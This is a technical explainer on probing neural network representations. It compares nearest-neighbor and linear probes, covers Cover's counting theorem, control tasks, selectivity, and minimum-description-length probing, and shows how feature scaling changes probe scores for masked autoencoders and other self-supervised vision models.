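With k = 1, a nearest-neighbor probe reproduces every label in its reference set, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbor. This is true even for random labels and for any number of examples, as long as no two examples with different labels have the same representation.

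Voting reduces this capacity. Suppose the labels are coin flips and we test the probe on its own reference set. With k = 3, an example's own label wins if at least one of the two other neighbors shares it, so the probe gets 75% right. It gets 59% right with k = 21 and 53% with k = 201. A common rule of thumb is that the probe's effective flexibility is n/k, where n is the number of stored examples. If the neighborhoods did not overlap, there would be n/k of them, each with its own label. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, n/k is 64,000 with k = 20 and 6,400 with k = 200. A linear probe on ResNet-50 has about two million weights, but that number stays fixed as the reference set grows, while n/k increases.

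Choosing k and the distance measure is also a kind of fitting, because experimenters usually choose whatever scores best on labeled data. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), which uses neighbors to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, also adapts the voting rule to the labels. It caps k at the number of stored examples of the rarest sense to keep common senses from outvoting rare ones.

Choosing k and the distance function on validation data can inflate a nearest-neighbor probe's score only a little. Suppose an experimenter tries ten combinations on 1,000 validation examples of a two-class task, and none is better than chance. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of ten independent scores would average about 52.4%. In practice the scores are correlated, which makes the gain smaller, and scoring the chosen combination on a separate test set removes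 it. But if the experimenter learns the distance itself from the labels, for example by fitting a matrix A and measuring ‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖, the probe is as much a trained model as a linear probe is. With d features, A can have d² fitted entries.

Linear probes have the same problem when experimenters pick the best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a language model's answer to a medical question is correct, and scores them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but at the best layer it averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and writing style and reached 0.622 in one of them. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so most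 of the result is not due to layer selection, but a best-layer score of 0.60 would have been unconvincing.

### How many labelings can a linear probe fit?

Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 by counting. Take N points in d dimensions and consider all 2^N ways to divide them into two classes. Cover's theorem gives the number of these that a flat boundary can produce. For boundaries that need not pass through the origin, it is

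F(N, d) = 2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]

where C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N − 1. The points must be in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points. For other arrangements the formula is an upper limit, as *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the argument, which adds the points one at a time. Take a labeling of the old points that some boundary produces. If such a boundary can also pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, and the old labeling leads to two new ones. Otherwise the new point's side is already settled. Having to pass through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the number of labelings that double is the count for one dimension fewer:

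F(N+1, d) = F(N, d) + F(N, d−1)

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. For the centers of the four clusters in the previous section, the other two are the labeling that the linear probe could not fit and its reverse.

When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and the count is 2^N, so a linear probe can fit any labeling. Algebra gives the same result. For each class, a linear probe has d weights and one offset, and each example adds one equation for that class's logit. With no more equations than unknowns, and points in general position, the probe can give every example any logits we choose.

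A layer of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 features, so a linear probe has 3,585 unknowns per class, one weight for each feature plus a bias. With 1,024 labeled examples, there are only 1,024 equations per class, and the probe can fit all 2^1024 two-class labelings. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the representation encodes the labels. The probe can fit every labeling of up to 3,585 examples. At twice that number, 7,170, it can still fit exactly half of all labelings, but at 7,500 it can fit fewer than one in 10,000.

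These figures are upper limits for real layers. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labelings are possible when the points are not in general position. If the 1,024 representations all lay in a 200-dimensional subspace, the guarantee would hold for at most 201 examples. Activations rarely lie exactly in such a subspace, but a penalty or early stopping has a similar effect because it keeps the probe from fully using low-variance directions.

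### What a held-out score rules out

Scoring the probe on new examples keeps the most obvious form of memorization from raising its score. A probe trained on labels shuffled across examples may fit the training set perfectly, but nothing it learns applies to the test set. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran this check on 13 language models with a three-class label describing the evidence in a prompt. Across the models, accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% with the real labels and from 32.6% to 34.1% with shuffled labels.

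Comparing training and held-out scores can also show how common memorization is. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 small-network probes with 1,024 hidden units placed the right answer among their top ten guesses for at least 95% of training examples. Of these, 426 did so for fewer than 10% of test examples.

However, test examples often overlap with the training examples. The word "walk" may occur a hundred times in the training sentences and ten times in the test sentences. A probe that can identify the word from its representation can memorize that "walk" is a verb and be right on most of the test occurrences, even if the layer has no common pattern for verbs. These correct answers raise the held-out score. A high held-out score also doesn't show whether the layer has already computed the label or only preserves the information a powerful probe needs to compute it, because the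 probe's rule can work on new examples too.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. For each task, they built a control task with the same inputs and the same set of possible outputs, but assigned each distinct word a random output that stayed the same in every context. Grammatical information doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorizing its output, which works only for words that occurred in training. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

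The representations came from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and the sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-labeled grammar. One task was to predict the part of speech of each word out of 45 tags. For its control, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word, with about the same tag frequencies as in real text. They compared a linear probe with networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, then limited the probes to 10 hidden units or, for the linear probe, to a weight matrix of rank 10:

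| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The three full-size probes are almost equal on the real task, but the two networks could have reached most of their accuracy by memorizing words. The linear probe also memorizes a lot, even though, by Cover's count, a flat boundary in ELMo's 1,024 dimensions cannot fit an arbitrary labeling of nearly a million training words. It can do this because every occurrence of a word gets the same arbitrary label, and a few thousand frequent words make up most of a newspaper's text.

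The other task was to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. In the control version, each distinct word was assigned one fixed rule for its parent, which was always the word itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with one weight matrix, reached 89.0% accuracy on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. With two hidden layers, accuracy on the real task rose to 93.9% and selectivity to 1.9. So the networks probably find something about sentence structure that the bilinear probe misses, although they could also memorize more.

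Dropout randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the larger part-of-speech network from 4.2 to 3.4. Smaller hidden layers and a penalty on large weights worked better. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words.

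Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may come from word identity, which is easier to recover there.

### A prediction for nearest neighbors

No one seems to have published the score of a nearest-neighbor probe on a control task, but we can work out roughly what to expect. Let q be the probability that an input's nearest neighbor is another occurrence of the same word. In the control task that neighbor always has the right label. A neighbor that is a different word has the right label only by coincidence, with probability c. For k = 1,

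control accuracy ≈ q + (1 − q)c

In the real task, let a be the probability that a neighbor with the same word has the same part of speech, and b the probability that a neighbor with a different word does. Then

real accuracy ≈ qa + (1 − q)b

selectivity ≈ (1 − q)(b − c) − q(1 − a)

Suppose a = 0.95, b = 0.80 and c = 0.08. In a layer where occurrences of the same word cluster tightly, so q = 0.95, the probe would score 94% on the real task and 95% on the control, a selectivity of about −1. In a layer that groups words more by their role in the sentence, so q = 0.50, it would score 88% and 54%, a selectivity of 34. The second layer has lower accuracy but gives much better evidence of a general pattern for parts of speech.

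So a nearest-neighbor probe on an early layer should memorize words about as well as the large networks did, without any training. A larger k would weaken this memorization for rare words, because a word with three stored occurrences cannot win a plain vote among 20 neighbors. The experimenter can also inspect the neighbors, an advantage that *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* points out, and count how many are the same word. Removing those neighbors from the vote would leave only b, the accuracy among different words, which is what the experimenter wants to measure.

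### The dispute over memorization

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be bad at memorizing. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between label and representation. For any probe,

I(y; z) ≥ H(y) − H_q(y | z)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H_q(y | z) is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data. Every probe gives a lower limit, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest one. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex, and it makes no sense to ask whether a high score comes from the probe or the representation.

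Pimentel and colleagues also criticize control tasks for giving each word a single label. This removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table can therefore solve the task as well as any method, by returning the label the word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. They note that this table has no learned parameters. A nearest-neighbor probe approximates the table when occurrences of a word cluster. Maximizing selectivity then means choosing a probe that is bad at using such a table, although remembering words is part of knowing a language.

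"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes comparing the representation with a baseline vector that depends only on the word and not on its context. Its experiments tested the multilingual language model BERT on 11 languages, using the best of 50 probe networks for each estimate. BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in only five languages, and by at most 9% of the label's total uncertainty. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT gave more information in all 11 languages, by at most 12%.

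Much like a control task, this baseline shows how well a probe can score from word identity alone. The disagreement is about how to treat that result. Memorizing words is legitimate if the claim is only that a label can be predicted from a layer, but it is a competing explanation of the score if the claim is that the layer has a common pattern for nouns that extends to unfamiliar ones. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would measure only information already present in the sentence, and that future work should focus on how easily that information can be extracted. Limits on the probe are useful for studying this.

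A second objection is to the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values. The paper used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a short prefix of artificial input vectors and has the frozen model itself produce the label.

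| Method | Parts of speech, trained | Control, trained | Parts of speech, random | Control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy was lower on the random model than on the trained one for all three methods, so it doesn't depend only on the probe's capacity. GPT-2 doesn't encode the link between a word and its random tag, but the probe has to recognize the word before it can learn that link, and recognizing words is easier in the trained model. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random model, prompting barely beat the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least by itself.

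The finding fits Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, in which the same probe had different control accuracy on different representations. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It is most useful for comparing probes on the same layer. A difference in selectivity between two layers may only mean that words are easier to recognize from one of them.

### Counting bits instead of errors

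*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort needed to achieve a probe's accuracy. In its setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

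The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, at log₂ C bits each for C classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks:

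total bits = t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | zᵢ, labels in earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over all later examples. A probe that needs few examples gets a short code, while one that has to memorize uses many bits to encode the early blocks.

Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and its control, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before any context enters:

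| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Online code, real task | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control task, whose labels are meaningless, than on the real task, but the code for the control labels was much longer. The variational code showed the same pattern and also pruned unneeded units from the probe. On layer 1, it shrank the probe's hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real task but only to 272 and 260 for the control. Ranking the two tasks by layer 0 accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the ten probe sizes, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

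Voita and Titov did not test nearest neighbors. The variational code does not suit a nearest-neighbor probe, which has no weights to send. The probe uses stored labels instead, and sending them all first would leave nothing to compress. The online code needs only a probability for each new label given the earlier ones, which the neighbors' vote can provide. After each block, Alice and Bob add the new labels to the reference set, with no retraining.

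One adjustment is necessary. If no neighbor has the correct label, the vote gives it probability zero and the code becomes infinitely long. Adding a small constant α to every count solves this:

p(class c) = (votes for c + α) / (k + αC)

With k = 10, 45 classes and α = 0.01, sending a label takes 0.06 bits if all ten neighbors have that label and 10 bits if they all share a different one. Alice and Bob also have to agree on k and the distance measure, but fitting these by choosing one of ten combinations adds only 3.3 bits to the total.

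Such a code should separate the real task from its control even when the final accuracies are equal, though this too is a prediction. In the control, the label of each distinct word can only be guessed at its first occurrence. With 45 tags, that label takes up to 5.5 bits to encode, or up to 220 kilobits for 40,000 distinct words. In the real task, the probe can predict a new word's label from other words with the same role, if the layer places them nearby.

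### Untrained networks and random features

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the representation with one from an untrained network, which shows how much of the score comes from the input, the architecture and the probe. The result depends on how much of the network is untrained. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through random recurrent layers, and a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for that layer, so the probe on the random network probably relied more on word identity. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, including its word vectors, and a linear probe's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 38.8%.

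Voita and Titov also kept the trained word vectors and randomized the layers above them. On the first of those layers, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The trained network had the shorter code in nearly every comparison. The exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code on the second layer was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one.

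Pure noise can also serve as a control. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) tried to sort 37 photographs of emeralds into three clarity classes, using four pretrained image networks with 768 features each. For comparison, they gave every image 768 random numbers from a normal distribution. They tested each photograph with a classifier trained on the other 36 and averaged the AUROC over the classes. Noise scored 0.474 with logistic regression, 0.434 with a linear support vector machine and 0.403 with a random forest, but 0.689 with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. With XGBoost, two of the four real networks had a lower AUROC than the noise, and none had a higher accuracy than the noise's 67.6%.

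Hackett and colleagues conclude that results from nonlinear classifiers need caution with so few images, and they rely mainly on the linear probes. But capacity alone cannot explain the high score on random numbers. Random numbers contain no information about the labels, so any classifier, however flexible, has an expected score of about 0.5 or slightly below on unseen images. The linear probe scored near chance, although it too can fit every labeling of 37 points in 768 dimensions. The high score more likely occurred by chance. For the real networks, XGBoost scores of 0.706 and 0.713 had permutation p-values of about 0.02, meaning that shuffled labels scored at least as high in about 2% of trials, and a score of 0.604 had a p-value of 0.12. A score of 0.689 may therefore occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the probability that at least one of four classifiers scores that high is roughly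 11%. Repeating the control with many sets of random numbers would show how widely the scores vary. The study did not include a nearest-neighbor probe, but the same variation would affect it.

### How researchers design controls now

The interpretability research survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a control task, using the simplest adequate probe, and comparing it with probes on random representations. It describes a control task as random labels for the inputs but doesn't specify what the randomness should preserve. Shuffling the labels separately for each example almost guarantees chance accuracy on held-out data. This can expose an error in the procedure, but it can't show whether the probe remembers words or exploits some other regularity.

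A random control can also make selectivity look too good. The control in *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each of 191 multiple-choice questions about images a random letter from A to D. The real answer is "A" for 71 of them, so a probe that always answered "A" would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control, a selectivity of 12 points without any use of the representation. The paper's probes had a selectivity of more than 25 points.

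More careful designs identify a shortcut the probe might take and control for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a language model's written reasoning and inserted each into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe predicted whether the inserted state would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well by estimating a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, to test how well the probe could recover position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so the probe could learn only each position's success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552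 for the two controls. Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all states from the same question together in each training-test split, so that the probe could not benefit from recognizing the question.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that track a changing quantity along a sequence, such as the depth of nested brackets. It moves each sequence's entire series of labels to another sequence, which preserves how the labels depend on position and on each other. Over ten shuffles, average control accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy expected from position alone, while probes trained on the real labels reached 94% to 100%.

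Word-based controls are still used, but their results need careful interpretation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity throughout training for a word's distance from its grammatical parent and its depth in the sentence tree, although selectivity rose steadily as the models trained. A negative value here means that word identity is easier to extract than the property. The layer may still have learned something about sentence structure. In the paper's tasks about short word sequences, no sequence appeared in both the training and test data. Memorization therefore did so badly on the control that selectivity was higher than the real score, which is why the real score has to be reported as well.

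*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks of this kind do not apply to the task it studies, counting the letters in words, because a probe could not memorize the answers from the words' surface form. But a word's spelling determines its letter count, so the argument holds only if the test words are absent from the training data.

Some studies instead compare the probe's score with scores from simpler inputs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels and two such controls. One compresses each hidden state to 64 features by a random projection, and the other predicts the label from short strings of characters in the text, without the hidden states. If the second control scored as well as the probe, the text's wording could explain the score without the language model's processing.

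Controls that change only the labels take little compute with a nearest-neighbor probe. A linear probe has to be fitted again for each new set of labels, but the nearest stored examples stay the same when the labels change. The experimenter can therefore search for them once and repeat the vote with thousands of random labelings.

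## How much do feature scaling and probe settings change the scores?

Rescaling the features can change a linear probe's accuracy by 35 percentage points, even when the network, images and labels stay the same. The best-documented case is the masked autoencoder (MAE), a self-supervised vision transformer. During training, some patches of each image are hidden. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a smaller decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. After training, researchers discard the decoder and probe the encoder.

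### One network, three recipes

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, compared six self-supervised models and a supervised one, DeiT, on ImageNet. They ran a nearest-neighbor probe with k = 20 on each published network, then fitted linear probes with the recipes of three earlier projects, DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE. The DINO recipe uses batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.001, and the MoCo v3 recipe uses batches of 4,096 and a rate of 3. The MAE recipe has a rate of 0.1, batches of 16,384 and a batch normalization layer before the classifier, which standardizes every feature. Lee and colleagues also tried the other two recipes with this layer added:

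| Model | Neighbors | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | MAE recipe | DINO recipe, standardized | MoCo v3 recipe, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (supervised) | 79.3% | 79.4% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| Mugs | 75.4% | 77.9% | 72.4% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| iBOT | 74.9% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 75.9% |
| MSN | 74.8% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| DINO | 74.4% | 76.9% | 70.5% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 75.3% |
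| MoCo v3 | 68.2% | 47.8% | 73.2% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| MAE | 27.3% | 32.3% | 59.1% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 67.4% |

Adding a normalization layer to the DINO recipe, and changing nothing else, raises MAE's score from 32.3% to 67.4% and MoCo v3's from 47.8% to 73.1%. Once the features are standardized, each model's scores under the three recipes differ by at most 1.6 points. Standardization slightly lowers the scores of models that already had a suitable recipe. MoCo v3, for example, loses 1.1 points under its own recipe.

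With standardized features, all three recipes also rank the seven models in the same order as the nearest-neighbor probe. But the gaps between models differ greatly between the two kinds of probe. MAE is 41 points behind MoCo v3 with the nearest-neighbor probe and only five or six points behind with standardized linear probes. MAE is also the only model with the larger "base" network, because no small version was available, so its scores are probably higher than a small version's would be.

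Other training methods can produce the same pattern. When Lee and colleagues trained Mugs with only one of its three components, the linear scores under the three recipes were 31.3%, 59.5% and 66.4%, almost the same as MAE's.

### Why a fixed budget makes scale matter

Feature scaling doesn't affect a linear probe that has no regularization penalty and is trained to its optimum. Batch normalization doesn't give the probe any new decision boundaries, because the linear layer can absorb the normalization after training, as Lehner, Alkin and colleagues (2023) note in *Contrastive Tuning*. But standardization does change how close the probe gets to its optimum before training stops.

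Gradient descent is slow to fit directions with little variance, as the earlier formula for squared error shows. On ImageNet, the DINO recipe takes about 125,000 steps and the MoCo v3 recipe about 28,000. If we take the listed learning rates at face value and a useful direction has a variance of 0.001, a rate of 0.001 leaves 88% of the error along that direction after 125,000 steps, while a rate of 3 leaves less than 1% after 2,000 steps. But a rate of 3 makes training unstable along any direction with a variance above 2/3, because each step overshoots so far that the error grows.

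Some representations have no good learning rate, because any rate low enough for the directions with the most variance makes the probe learn too slowly along useful directions with the least. Momentum, a decaying learning rate and the cross-entropy loss all change the exact numbers but don't remove the problem. Standardizing the features reduces it, but when features are correlated, some directions can still have much less variance than others.

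The table fits this explanation. Switching from the DINO recipe to the MoCo v3 recipe, which has a much higher learning rate, raises MAE's score by 27 points and MoCo v3's by 25, and lowers the scores of the other four self-supervised models by three to six points. Lee and colleagues found that MAE and MoCo v3 have the widest overall spread of activations, which seems to contradict the explanation because a wider spread should make training faster at a given learning rate. However, a few very large features can produce a wide spread even if all the others are tiny.

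### A few features with most of the variance

In *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024) found this in MAE. They probed image patches from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, to predict whether each showed road, a car, vegetation or another class. The labeled set had 72 images, four from each of 18 cities, and the nearest-neighbor probe used k = 1. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by the total area they cover, then averages the result over classes.

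| Model | Neighbor mIoU | Linear mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.310 | 0.33 |
| DINO | 0.345 | 0.383 |
| DINOv2 | 0.496 | 0.590 |
| MAE | 0.058 | 0.375 |
| SimMIM | 0.075 | 0.156 |

MAE scores almost as high as DINO on the linear probe but only a sixth as high on the nearest-neighbor probe. MAE's linear probe included batch normalization, and its score was 2.5 times lower without it. In DINO and the supervised network, the 768 features have fairly similar variances. In MAE and SimMIM, which both learn by reconstructing pixels, a few features have very large variances and many others have almost none. A patch's nearest neighbors in these two networks are therefore the patches with similar values on those few high-variance features.

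Vanyan and colleagues then removed the features with the highest variance. Without the top 10, MAE's neighbor score rose from 0.058 to 0.170, and without the top 200 it reached 0.295. The linear score on Cityscapes did not fall. Removing more features lowered both scores. On ADE20K, which has more varied scenes, removing 200 features raised the neighbor score from 0.006 to 0.043 but lowered the linear score from 0.066 to 0.056, so these features are sometimes useful.

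These networks apply layer normalization to their final activations, but this does not put the features on a common scale, because it rescales each vector across its own features. Standardization does so by rescaling each feature across all examples. When Vanyan and colleagues passed MAE's features through the linear probe's batch normalization layer before the neighbor search, the neighbor score improved almost as much as it had from removing 200 features. The same step also improved SimMIM's neighbor score, but batch normalization made SimMIM's linear probe considerably worse, so standardization is not a safe default for every network.

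The large features are nearly the same on every dataset. Of the top 200 on Cityscapes, 196 are also in the top 200 on ADE20K, compared with about 52 expected by chance. They contain some information about the scene. Their values at a central patch predict how much of the image is road, building or vegetation with an average R² of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for all 768 features. But the other 568 features alone reach 0.67, so most of this information is redundant.

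Vanyan and colleagues suggest that the large features store pixel-level detail, because setting them to zero raised the decoder's reconstruction error from 0.163 to 0.199. But setting the 200 features with the lowest variance to zero raised the error to 1.173, and features that hardly vary cannot contain much detail about an image. The decoder probably relies on their usual constant values, so zeroing them produces inputs unlike those it was trained on. The test therefore can't show what the large features do.

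### Do MAE features lack semantic content?

A low neighbor score on raw features is poor evidence that semantic content is missing. Vanyan and colleagues raised MAE's neighbor score on Cityscapes fivefold just by removing its largest features. Removing features cannot add information about the classes, so that information was already in the smaller features, which the distance measure had given almost no weight. MAE's low neighbor scores are therefore weak support for Lehner and colleagues' description of masked image models' representations as lacking abstraction. Scale does not explain the entire difference between MAE and DINO, since MAE without its 200 largest features still scores 0.295, compared with 0.345 for DINO.

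On ImageNet, more of the difference seems to come from how MAE arranges images. Lehner and colleagues standardized the features so a few large ones could not dominate, then grouped the validation images into 1,000 clusters by distance and matched the clusters to the classes. Even so, only 11% to 14% of images fell in a cluster matched to the right class with MAE, depending on network size, compared with 50% to 52% with iBOT. On a set of 15 dog breeds, some of the MAE clusters separated dogs photographed indoors from those photographed outdoors, which is a meaningful grouping but has little to do with breed.

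The same paper shows that a little training can change this arrangement. Its method, contrastive tuning, attaches a small network to a frozen MAE encoder and trains it to match each view of an image to a close neighbor of another view of the same image. It then trains the upper half of the encoder on the same task for about 20 epochs, without labels. For the public "large" MAE, this raised neighbor accuracy from 60.6% to 77.3% and linear accuracy from 75.8% to 80.2%, narrowing the gap between the probes from about 15 points to three. Tuning changes the network, so the network could also have learned something new about the classes. But linear accuracy rose much less than neighbor accuracy, which suggests that tuning mainly brought together images of the same class that a linear probe could already separate from other classes.

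In *Masked Swingers*, Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) found that the two probes can disagree even after standardization. In their Half-Swingers method, an MAE decoder reconstructs two views of an image using the class token from only one of them, which encourages the token to summarize what the views have in common. They standardized the features for the neighbor probe. After 800 epochs, Half-Swingers beat their own MAE by 4.2 points on the neighbor probe but scored slightly lower on the linear probe, at 63.9% versus 65.0%. After fine-tuning, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other. The advantage on the neighbor probe depended on the pretraining settings. It was 4.2 points with the best settings for each method, but averaged only 0.5 points across all nine settings they tried.

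### Results from other kinds of data

MAE's unusually large gap between the probes does not appear in satellite images. In *Less Is More*, an MAE trained on images of the United States averaged 61.9% with neighbors and 69.0% with linear probes over five classification tasks. That 7.1-point gap is close to those of DINOv2 (6.5) and LeJEPA (7.7), both trained for the paper on a different satellite archive. Patch vectors were averaged, and the distance measure was chosen for each task on validation data. Either choice could have helped the neighbor probe. The tasks also have far fewer classes than ImageNet.

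MAE features give the opposite result on sound recordings, where they do very badly even on a linear probe. In *Masked Autoencoders with Limited Data*, Liu, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) used three MAE models trained on spectrograms to identify 1,212 animal species from recordings. Linear probes reached only 2.4% to 3.5% accuracy, while fine-tuned models of the same kind reached about 58% to 63%. BirdMAE had the lowest linear score and the highest after fine-tuning. A poorly trained probe might explain some of this gap, but the worst recipe in Lee and colleagues' comparison only halved MAE's linear score, and here fine-tuned accuracy is about twenty times linear-probe accuracy. It seems more likely that the features for telling species apart were not linearly accessible before fine-tuning.

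Linear probes can still be a good guide to fine-tuning results within one family of models. In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) trained masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with different encoder and decoder depths, patch sizes and masking ratios. They found nearly identical trends with linear probes and fine-tuning.

Hackett and colleagues argue that MAE contains class information that only nonlinear probes can use. On their emerald photographs, MAE's AUROC rose from 0.636 with logistic regression to 0.713 with XGBoost, while the supervised network's fell from 0.768 to 0.604. They also painted dark inclusions into photographs of 21 clear stones. This changed the logistic probe's prediction for none of the stones with MAE features, compared with 38% with features from SigLIP2, a network trained to match images with text. So the linear probe on MAE features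 was insensitive to inclusions, but their main evidence for nonlinear information is the XGBoost score, which was hardly higher than the score for random numbers.

### Whitening

Standardization leaves the correlations between features in place. Whitening removes them as well, by computing

z′ = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Afterwards every direction has a variance of one.

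*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that after whitening, a linear probe and a simple distance-based rule agree. Take two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1, with mean representations μ₊ and μ₋. The linear probe that minimizes squared error has the weights

w = ½ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

After whitening, Σ is the identity matrix, so w points along the line between the two class means. Assigning each input to the closer class mean then gives the same boundary as the rule based on w. On raw features, Σ⁻¹ usually changes the direction of w, and the two rules give different boundaries. The proof does not cover individual neighbors, so linear and nearest-neighbor probes can still give different results when a class is made up of several clusters.

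Whitening has the drawback of enlarging directions that contain only noise. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measures this with a reverse probe, which predicts a network's features from known properties of the images. For DINOv3's class token, standardization lowered the average R² only slightly, from 0.181 to 0.175. With whitening, R² was 0.26 for the 12 largest principal components, 0.174 for the 32 largest and 0.009 for all 768. The smallest components have almost no relation to the known properties, but whitening makes them count as much as the others.

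Whitening all the components would probably lower a nearest-neighbor probe's accuracy, as it did in the earlier experiment with the sparse manifold transform. It is safer to whiten only the leading components and use validation data to choose how many.

### Distance and vote weights

Cosine similarity does not correct unequal feature scales, because a feature that is 100 times larger than another stays 100 times larger when the vector is scaled to length one. Lehner and colleagues used cosine similarity and still found a 15-point gap between the two probes on the large MAE.

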